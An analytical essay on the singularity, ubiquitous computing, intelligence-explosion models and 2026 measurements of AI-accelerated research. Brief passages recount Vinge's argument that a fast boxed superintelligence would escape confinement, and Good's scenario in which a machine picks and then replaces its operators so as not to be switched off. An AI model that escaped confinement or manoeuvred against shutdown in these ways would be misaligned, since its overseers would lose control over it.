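# The Technological Singularity, Ubiquitous Computing and the Place of Humans beside Superintelligent Machines

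## What the singularity and ubiquitous computing mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for present models of human affairs to apply. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea. Ubiquitous computing is the spread of computers through everyday objects and places, so that people use them without paying attention to them. It began at a corporate laboratory in California, among researchers who were unhappy with the personal computer.

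Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and novelist, connected the two ideas in a paper he gave in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. Most of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is about a coming runaway growth in intelligence, but Vinge also remarked that if networks had by then spread into embedded systems (the small computers inside cars, ovens and thermostats), it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". His wording leaves open whether the network would itself be the mind, or only what a mind running elsewhere uses to sense and act. Two years earlier, Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), had described much the same network in *Scientific American*, but he did not want it to have a mind.

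### Three senses of "singularity"

"Singularity" was first a mathematical term for a point where a quantity exceeds every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists then adopted it for the centre of a collapsed star, where density becomes infinite in theory. Around that centre lies the event horizon, a boundary from behind which no light reaches an outside observer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) traces the word through both fields before turning to history in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. The 1/x example illustrates growth, while the event horizon illustrates a limit on what an observer can see.

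The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is a sentence in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a long memorial article that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for fellow mathematicians after his friend died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who did much to shape the electronic computer. Ulam recalls a conversation with him about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam summarises the conversation rather than quoting it, and does not make clear which of them chose the word. The sentence does not mention thinking machines, and just before it Ulam describes von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. Later writers have read a good deal into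 the sentence. Kurzweil, for example, finds in it the claim that progress is exponential, though a process can accelerate in many ways and Ulam names none of them.

In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, and argued that such a machine could design better machines, which would cause an "intelligence explosion". The passage doesn't use the word "singularity", and its claim differs from Ulam's. Technology could speed up for a century because of more laboratories and better schools, without machines designing anything, and an intelligence explosion could begin in a decade when everything else had stalled.

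Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a limit on foresight, which he describes in the 1993 paper as the point where "our old models must be discarded". He had already used the term in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and in his 1986 novel, *Marooned in Realtime*. He drew part of his evidence from science fiction, which he also wrote. Writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their most diligent extrapolations led to it in the near future. Vinge explained this by analogy with evolution. Animals solve new problems at about the pace of natural selection, while humans can run what-ifs in their heads and solve many of them thousands of times faster. Minds that ran the same simulations at much higher speeds would be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals. He thought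 superhuman intelligence could arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people joined very closely to their machines, or in people whom biologists had improved. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity. He noticed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and thought that this alone would lead to a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

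Kurzweil defines the singularity more loosely, as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In this view, growth rates stay finite, and history would only appear to break to people who have not enhanced themselves. Kurzweil also holds that people today can make "meaningful statements" about life afterwards. When the writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential curve has no special point on it, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. Kurzweil said the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, not to infinity. It is difficult to see past the horizon, but physicists can still reason about what is inside.

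Vinge and Kurzweil both describe the singularity as a horizon, and both discuss what might lie beyond it, but they base their forecasts on different grounds. Kurzweil extrapolates measured trends through the transition, relying on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He expects the minds that emerge to continue human civilisation because people will have merged with their technology. Vinge speculates about immortality and what might become of unaltered humans, but he relies on analogies, which he says are all he has.

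The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the resulting muddle into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each has a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support each other. That change feeds on itself, that smarter minds would make a stranger world, and that smarter minds would be good at making minds smarter still are easy to believe together. The strong claims tend to collide:

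- **Accelerating change:** technology follows smooth curves, so that a forecaster can date inventions in advance with fair precision.
- **Event horizon:** nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence explosion:** each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress jumps to the speed of electronics.

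A forecast of the year 2099 that extends Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts both of the other strong claims. It describes a world that superhuman minds will have made, and it assumes those minds will advance technology at the pace human engineers set.

In its strong form, the event-horizon claim looks the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. He argues that predicting its exact moves requires playing at its level. That is true, but a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still predict who will win. Superior intelligence makes the particular steps harder to predict than the outcome, at least when the observer knows the more intelligent party's goal.

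Not everyone separates the senses so sharply. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) argues that all careful accounts share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and that the word seems to come from black holes rather than mathematics. This fits Vinge and Kurzweil but not Ulam's sentence, which Eden treats as canonical. Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence, and he wrote it for mathematicians some years before physicists began to talk of "black holes". Eden's distinction between a singularity of machines and one of amplified humans is more convincing. Vinge calls the human route intelligence amplification, in which close coupling with computers raises human intelligence. In a singularity of machines, people face a superintelligence separate from themselves, whereas under amplification some people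 become superintelligent and the rest face them.

### Computers that disappear

Weiser's idea of ubiquitous computing began in late 1987, when researchers at PARC proposed building wall-sized flat displays and colleagues in other laboratories began to imagine computing that did not sit on a desk. Anthropologists at PARC, led by Lucy Suchman, were also observing how people used technology, which did not always match what they said they did. A research programme followed in early 1988. Weiser, Gold and Brown recall in *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s* that it was at first only an answer to the faults of the personal computer, which was too complex, demanded too much attention, cut people off from one another and had taken over their desks. Members and affiliates of PARC's Computer Science Laboratory came up with the name in April 1989. Biographical notes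 that credit Weiser with coining it in 1988 probably give the date of the programme instead.

Weiser's 1991 article *The Computer for the 21st Century* starts from the claim that the most profound technologies are those that disappear. His main example is writing. In industrial countries, print covers street signs, shop fronts and sweet wrappers, and literate people take in the words without noticing that they are reading. Weiser attributes this to psychology, arguing that once people have learned something well enough, they stop being aware of it and can focus on what they wanted it for.

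Electric motors disappeared more literally. A workshop around 1900 had one engine that drove dozens or hundreds of machines through shafts and pulleys. Once motors became small and cheap, each tool could have its own, and later one machine could contain many. Weiser counted 22 motors and 25 solenoids (electromagnetic switches and plungers) in the shop manual of a typical car. A driver paying close attention might notice each one starting, but would gain nothing by it.

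Weiser's group built computers in three sizes to try this out. Tabs were about an inch across, like sticky notes that could change their own text. Pads were the size of a sheet of paper, and boards were wall displays of about 40 by 60 inches on which people wrote with electronic chalk. To estimate how many a room would need, Weiser counted the things in it that already displayed writing or a reading, such as book spines, clocks, labels on controls and scraps of paper. He arrived at more than 100 tabs, 10 or 20 pads and one or two boards. No one would own a particular pad. Weiser called pads "scrap computers", after scrap paper, and thought that a pad people had to carry from place to place was a failure. He objected to powerful portable computers for the same reason, comparing them to a single very important book in a world without street signs.

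Very little of this required machine intelligence, but tabs and boards did need data on their own location. People at PARC wore badges that sent their identity to receivers around the building. With these signals alone, doors could open for the right person, telephone calls could be forwarded to wherever someone was, and diaries could be filled in automatically (several people in one room for an hour is probably a meeting). Weiser wrote that a computer can adapt usefully without "even a hint of artificial intelligence" if it merely has data on which room it is in. In a story late in his article, a woman called Sal wakes to an alarm clock that has detected her stirring and offers coffee, though it responds to only two words, "yes" and "no".

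Two years later, in *Some Computer Science Issues in Ubiquitous Computing*, Weiser (1993) defined ubiquitous computing as making many computers available throughout the physical environment, but effectively invisible to the user. According to the abstract of *The motivations of ubiquitous computing*, a later history, many readers mistake the vision for a plan to put computers everywhere. A house with forty appliances that kept sounding alerts would not meet Weiser's definition, because the user would keep noticing them.

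### Capability and ubiquity

The singularity concerns how capable a system is, while ubiquitous computing concerns where people encounter computers and how much attention they must give them. Either could exist without the other.

If a superhuman system ran in one sealed building with no outside connection, it could redesign itself through the intelligence explosion Good described and become the most capable thing on Earth. Nobody outside could foresee what it would think of next. But every thermostat and door lock in the world could still run on its own few lines of code, and the streets would look the same as before. The singularity in Ulam's sense, which concerns the way people live, would not yet have happened.

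The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge replied by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. Five years of the prisoner's thought would take less than three minutes of the guards' time, and Vinge had little doubt that over a period of years the prisoner would find a way out. If he is right, high capability tends to spread, but this depends on guards, locks and motives, and a mind could be superhuman without ever escaping.

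Weiser's programme could succeed completely in a city where every lamp post, pipe and parking space has a chip that does one small thing, even if no machine there were as intelligent as a mouse. Vinge described something close to this as the future without a singularity, in which hardware stops improving, signal processing is by then superb and cheap, and nothing ever "wakes up". Adding more chips extends the reach of whatever controls them, but we can't tell from their number alone whether enough of them, joined together, could amount to a mind.

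### Superintelligence and social position

Good's term "ultraintelligent machine" has mostly given way to "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines this as an intellect that far exceeds even the most gifted people in almost every field, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. The definition doesn't depend on how the intellect is built, so an amplified human or a network could qualify as well as a machine. Speed alone may not be enough. Vinge calls a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman", and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at any speed, would produce one human insight.

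In December 2026 the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They are not yet superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. Their lead over humans is widest where a proof checker or a test can confirm the answer, and it is much less secure in open-ended work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. He described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to Kurzweil's sense of the word than to Vinge's.

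Social position here means who commands, who depends on whom, who can refuse, and what secures the arrangement between two parties. A party can command another and still depend on it. The best Vinge could hope for, for people who stayed unaltered, was benign treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". Kurzweil likewise expects superhuman intelligences to look like devoted servants to biological humans, and to need only a trivial part of their power to satisfy human wishes. In a dialogue he wrote for the same chapter, a woman named Molly hears how much the machines will revere her and concludes that she is going to be a pet. In both accounts, humans give the orders but depend on the servants for everything. Only the servants' goodwill secures the arrangement, and humans would have no remedy if the servants refused.

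Computers can change a person's social position without being highly intelligent. Weiser warned in 1991 that hundreds of computers in every room, all able to sense the people near them, could make earlier totalitarianism look like anarchy, and that employers and officials could misuse the data from the badges. Looking back in 1999, Weiser and colleagues described the problem as one of control more than privacy, because people can hardly tell what is controlling what when a system is both extensive and invisible. An office worker's badge doesn't give the worker orders, but a manager who can read its records has a new power over the worker.

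## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of machines that build better machines predates Good's term "intelligence explosion". In 1949 lectures, von Neumann argued that automata below a critical size can only build simpler ones, while those above it can build something more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing about the dangers of AI, quotes this argument and a 1959 paper in which Good applied a similar idea to intelligence. Good wrote that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, people could have it design a better one, and after that they would no longer need to work.

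Later writers usually quote the version from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up a few sentences of a long paper about brains, meaning and neural circuitry. In numbered steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it more probable than not that they would do so within the twentieth century.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
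3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each better machine could do the same in its turn, so the process runs away and leaves human intelligence far behind.

People designed the machine, so if it is better at design than they were, it ought to find improvements to itself that they missed. No equally simple argument guarantees another improvement after that. Even if the improvements continue, their total may be limited. If the first redesign adds one unit of intelligence, the next half a unit, the one after that a quarter, and so on, the total gain never reaches two units, although every machine is better than its predecessor. An explosion depends on how large the improvements are and how long each one takes, and Good's argument includes neither.

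Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, which is more than his argument requires. A machine that was bad at poetry and politics could still start an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at designing machines.

### Survival and docility

Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. This doesn't follow from the four steps, which lead to a very capable machine. Survival depends on that machine only if humanity faces a danger it cannot deal with alone.

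In his best-known line, Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A docile machine would ordinarily be one that does what its owners want, but Good was asking for one that would also explain to them how to control it. The owners would not know how beforehand, and they would have to trust the explanation.

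By 1970 Good was more worried. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he responded to the suggestion that people could keep a hand on the power switch. He said the machine could recommend its own operators, recommend paying them well, and choose older men who would not mind losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. A sensible committee might accept each of these proposals. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians, and he hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. This caution is hard to reconcile with hurrying to build the machine, unless the danger it would avert is coming sooner.

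### The society Good expected by 1978

Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay in the 1962 anthology *The Scientist Speculates*, describes how he expected artificial intelligence to affect people. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so Good thought that most of the difficulty in building an intelligent machine lay in the first step, matching a small lizard. He expected a machine with a baby's latent intelligence to cost many times more than one that matched the lizard, and one at the level of "the baby Newton" to cost only a little more than that. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

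In this essay, Good describes an explosion of science, which he defined as scientific development far faster than ever before. He expected major advances in medicine every month, and human scientists might have to "take a back seat". The machines would eliminate disease, which would lead to overpopulation, and design efficient low-grade robots, which would leave too few jobs. They would therefore need to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused.

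The robots would take their orders from people. Their "brains", though, would probably be in the main machines, which would communicate with the robots' bodies continually. A householder could tell a robot to sweep the floor, but the intelligence that worked out what sweeping involved would be in a central machine that the householder did not command. Good did not discuss what would happen if the householder wanted one thing and the central machine another. (In his scheme the network carries instructions from a mind at the centre. Vinge's suggestion that the network could itself be the mind came three decades later.)

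Good expected the central machines to link up and act as one. They would have an advantage over human committees, which are slowed by having to communicate through speech, and if the link was tight enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He eventually wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to merge. Good called this a possible route to world government. But in this scenario the machines themselves decide to merge, and Good doesn't explain why the merged machine would then accept instructions from the United Nations.

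"For what it is worth", he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### Whether such a machine is possible, and whether intelligence is one thing

Good raised several objections himself, including that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", just as firms and countries can grow too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but he preferred more ordinary explanations. Neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise, and the head may be about as large as it can be without making a person top-heavy. These two limits need not apply to a machine.

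Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If there were a ceiling, machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would be uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. Any intelligence explosion would then have to come from specially bred human geniuses. Good was badly wrong about the date. His account of these limited machines is a fair description of the language models of the early 2020s, but later models have surpassed it, as their results in mathematics show. He also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading models use artificial neural networks.

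Another objection is that "intelligence" may not be a single quantity that a machine can keep gaining. People and machines are both good at some things and bad at others. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, deals with this by measuring how much cheaper it has become to do a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. He presents this as a local measure of research capability, not a general ranking of minds.

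Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve AI from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into Good's loop, so the loop could continue while AI improved quickly at optimising algorithms, proving theorems and writing code, where a computer can check the result, and slowly at messier work. The intelligence explosion would then be limited to part of intellectual life, and human programmers would be "left far behind", in Good's phrase, well before diplomats were. The economists add that a narrow system might discover something that removes this difference in speed, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use.

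### When improvement feeds on itself

Suppose, then, that a single number I measures intelligence of the kind that is useful for designing machines. A simple model of the loop is

dI/dt = k × I^p

The left side is the speed at which intelligence rises. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly present intelligence affects further progress. If p is 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the speed of progress. If p is 0.5, doubling the intelligence multiplies the speed by only about 1.4, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. If p is 2, doubling the intelligence multiplies the speed by four.

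Suppose I starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year. For p = 0.5, the solution is I = (1 + t/4)², where t is the time in years. For p = 1, it is I = e^(t/2), which is ordinary exponential growth. For p = 2, it is I = 1/(1 − t/2), and the denominator reaches zero after two years.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.9 years | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | diverges |
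| 10 years | 12.25 | 148 | – |

Diminishing returns do not stop progress in this model. At p = 0.5, intelligence still grows without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year. If p is above 1, I becomes infinite 1/((p − 1)k) years from the start. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop applying before then.

The date of divergence is very sensitive to p. If p is 1.1, I diverges after 20 years, and at the end of the second year it is 2.87, compared with 2.72 for exponential growth. Someone who measured progress for two years with ordinary error could not tell the two curves apart. Burtsev similarly concludes from a more detailed model that a process that has just become self-amplifying can look like ordinary acceleration, and that money and computing power can produce fast progress without self-amplification.

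Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may not. Their condition for an explosion is the economist's version of p > 1: a 1 per cent rise in the quality of AI algorithms must raise the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent. Some of the effect is direct, because old ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The rest comes from a feedback loop in which better algorithms make more capable AI, which does more research. The model adds the two effects. If, for illustration, the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop's effect is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the loop's effect rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, even with no more staff or chips. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put the direct effect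 well below 1, so any explosion in AI would have to come from the loop.

The economists also tried to quantify this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Engineers at the company reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold, but the gain per point also seems to be rising. The economists call the calculation rough because there is almost no direct evidence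 of how much each point of capability adds to research. In a note for the research nonprofit METR (2026), two of them reviewed the reasons an acceleration might die out and found none overwhelming.

Good imagined one machine designing its successor, but Burtsev shows that the loop can also run through several organisations. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.6 of a similar improvement at the same laboratory and 0.6 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but across the two, each improvement leads to 1.2 more, so progress accelerates.

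### Experiments, chips and the length of a redesign

Good called the design of machines an intellectual activity, but designing an AI model also takes experiments, which need chips and time. In an estimate the economists cite, You (2025) found that about 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and the rest on the final training of models. If a project takes five months of thinking and five months of waiting for experiments, a machine that thinks infinitely fast can only cut it from ten months to five.

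How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. A cleverer researcher may choose better experiments and so need fewer, and Good would no doubt have expected this of an ultraintelligent machine.

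Some improvements may also need bigger computers to be useful. In an extreme case that the economists work through, capability equals the amount of computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality beyond the amount of computing power adds nothing. With computing power fixed at 10 units, capability could never exceed 100. More capable AI earns more money, which can buy more chips and raise the limit, but building factories and power stations takes much longer than thinking of better algorithms.

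Even with unlimited chips, each redesign takes some time. Suppose the first takes two years and doubles the machine's intelligence, and that a machine twice as intelligent works twice as fast. The next redesign takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

Infinitely many redesigns would fit into four years. This is a discrete version of the p = 2 equation, with k set to 0.25 so that the first doubling takes two years.

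If no redesign can take less than three months, because each new model must be trained and tested, the first four take 3.75 years in all. After that there are four redesigns a year indefinitely, which brings the total to only 29 by the end of the tenth year. The process now continues past four years, and nothing becomes infinite. The same holds for any minimum greater than zero, even an hour.

Progress would still be extremely fast. Four doublings a year multiply intelligence by 16 every year, for as long as further doublings are possible. Burtsev derives a matching limit on how fast small gains in research capability can multiply. Beyond a certain point, more research effort cannot raise that rate unless the development cycle gets shorter. With a minimum time per redesign, intelligence therefore grows exponentially instead of becoming infinite in a finite time, so there is no singularity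 in the mathematical sense.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet". Good's loop doesn't require full autonomy, only that better AI speeds up the making of still better AI, and researchers can try to measure that speedup.

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models and takes no payment from the companies that make them, assessed how much AI research and development had sped up at Anthropic. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews with staff. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified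 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because it expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to prevent one unless other inputs grew remarkably. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than twice that old pace. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thought that other causes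 had played a large part in late 2025.

Individual workers report much larger gains. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure comes partly from informal polls on Slack, and METR gave it very little weight. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this made each researcher more than twice as productive, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some colleagues disagreed. Even if programmers work 12 times as fast, a company that still has to wait for the same experiments will not progress 12 times as fast.

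METR's estimate is evidence that the loop exists and has become strong enough to matter, but it does not show that p is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, and the industry's training compute has been growing severalfold each year. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause, but not growth itself. People were also still running the process, with AI mostly assisting them. And the doubling might be a single step up, as a company goes from hardly using AI in its research to using it everywhere, after which the pace would settle at the new level. To distinguish a single step from a self-sustaining acceleration, researchers would need to see whether the next generation of models raises the pace again, and by how much.

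The estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that a computer can grade, where AI performs best, and because Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But some growth rates had risen again just before the assessment ended, so the estimate could also be too low. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data that would halt progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work and it was not confident in its latest view.

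Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

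In August 2026, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI was making its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, though Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

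## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the disappearing computer

Unlike Good's argument, which depends on a machine that can design machines, Kurzweil's depends only on a trend continuing. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he makes a general claim about evolution, supports it with a graph of a century of computing, and fits equations to the graph. He does imagine scientists a thousand times more intelligent than today's who use their intelligence to become more intelligent still. But he treats them as a product of the trend, which human engineers with steadily better tools can sustain until they arrive.

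### From cells to integrated circuits

Kurzweil argues that evolutionary processes accelerate through positive feedback, because they use the methods from one stage to create the next. By his account, the first cells took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, because people record each advance and build on it. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and now use existing computers to design new ones.

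Investment creates a second feedback, because people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of growth must itself grow, which he calls double exponential growth. On a logarithmic graph, where each step up the scale multiplies the quantity by ten, ordinary exponential growth is a straight line, while double exponential growth curves upwards.

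But no single method improves forever. Kurzweil calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm, and thinks each one follows an S-curve of slow growth, fast growth and then a plateau. As the plateau approaches, investors pay for research into a replacement. An essay that Kurzweil (2020) reprinted in *Celebrating* gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank during the 1950s until they could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios. In this history Moore's law is the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

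An obvious objection is that exponential growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, and that neither will run out soon. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but does not expect computing to reach that limit this century. His reply works only if a new paradigm is always ready in time. That has happened four times in computing, but the cruising speed of passenger jets has hardly increased since around 1960.

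The 2001 essay applies the law to "all of technology". Nine years later, Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, limited it to information technologies, arguing that storing or sending a bit takes almost no material. He dismissed critics who asked why razors had not kept gaining blades. The narrower law is more plausible, and airliners are no longer a counterexample. But it is also harder to test, because Kurzweil holds that a field comes under the law once it becomes an information technology, as he thought medicine just had. He can therefore always explain slow progress by saying that a field has not yet become one.

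Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the equipment for the 1890 US census. For each machine, he worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. He expected a straight line on the logarithmic scale but got an upward curve. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

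The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked points that fitted the curve he wanted. Kurzweil answered that extra points only made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought that some device from about 1901 gave better value for money than one from 2001. This answer is a good defence of the claim that value for money rose, which nobody seriously doubts, but a weaker defence of the claim that the growth rate rose too. The second claim depends on how the slope changes along the plot, and a few unusually expensive machines near the middle would make the curve after them look steeper.

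### The equations

In a sidebar to the essay, Kurzweil gives a simplified mathematical model. V is the power of computing for a given cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, t is time, and C1, C2 and so on are constants. He makes two assumptions:

V = C1 × W

W = C2 × Integral (0 to t) V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they give

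V = Ca × Cb^(Cc × t)

which is ordinary exponential growth, the p = 1 case of the simple model of Good's loop. (The integral also needs some knowledge to start from, because zero knowledge would stay at zero.) The equations don't distinguish between people and machines as the source of new knowledge, which is why Kurzweil can do without a self-designing machine.

Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because separate inventions usually multiply one another's effects. But steady exponential growth depends on this assumption. If computing power rose as the square root of knowledge, or as its square, the model would become the p = 0.5 or p = 2 case. Kurzweil gives no evidence for exact proportionality apart from the trend he wants the model to explain.

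To get the upward curve, he adds N, the amount people spend on computation, and lets knowledge grow with the total amount of computing:

N = C4^(C5 × t)

W = C2 × Integral (0 to t) (N × V)

From this he derives

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

and calls it a double exponential, which is a mistake. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). The growth rate then rises by the same amount every year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same percentage. His assumptions do lead to a double exponential if one solves them correctly:

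V = V0 × e^(a × (C4^(C5 × t) − 1))

Here V0 is the starting value and a combines the other constants. The algebraic slip therefore doesn't undermine the idea. A larger gap is that Kurzweil says better computers attract more money, but spending in his equations simply grows with time, without that feedback. Spending on computers also can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, and if it levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

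For the forecasts Kurzweil uses a separate formula, which he fitted to the twentieth-century data:

CPS/$1K = 10^(6.00 × ((20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100)) − 11.00)

CPS/$1K means calculations per second for $1,000. (The original has "A13", evidently a spreadsheet cell, in place of the year.) This one is a true double exponential, and it gives the following values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
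|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimates the capacity of a human brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He counts the human race as ten billion brains, or 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. He forecast that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of the whole race around 2049. These dates follow from the growth curve, whose formula passes the two levels in late 2023 and early 2049.

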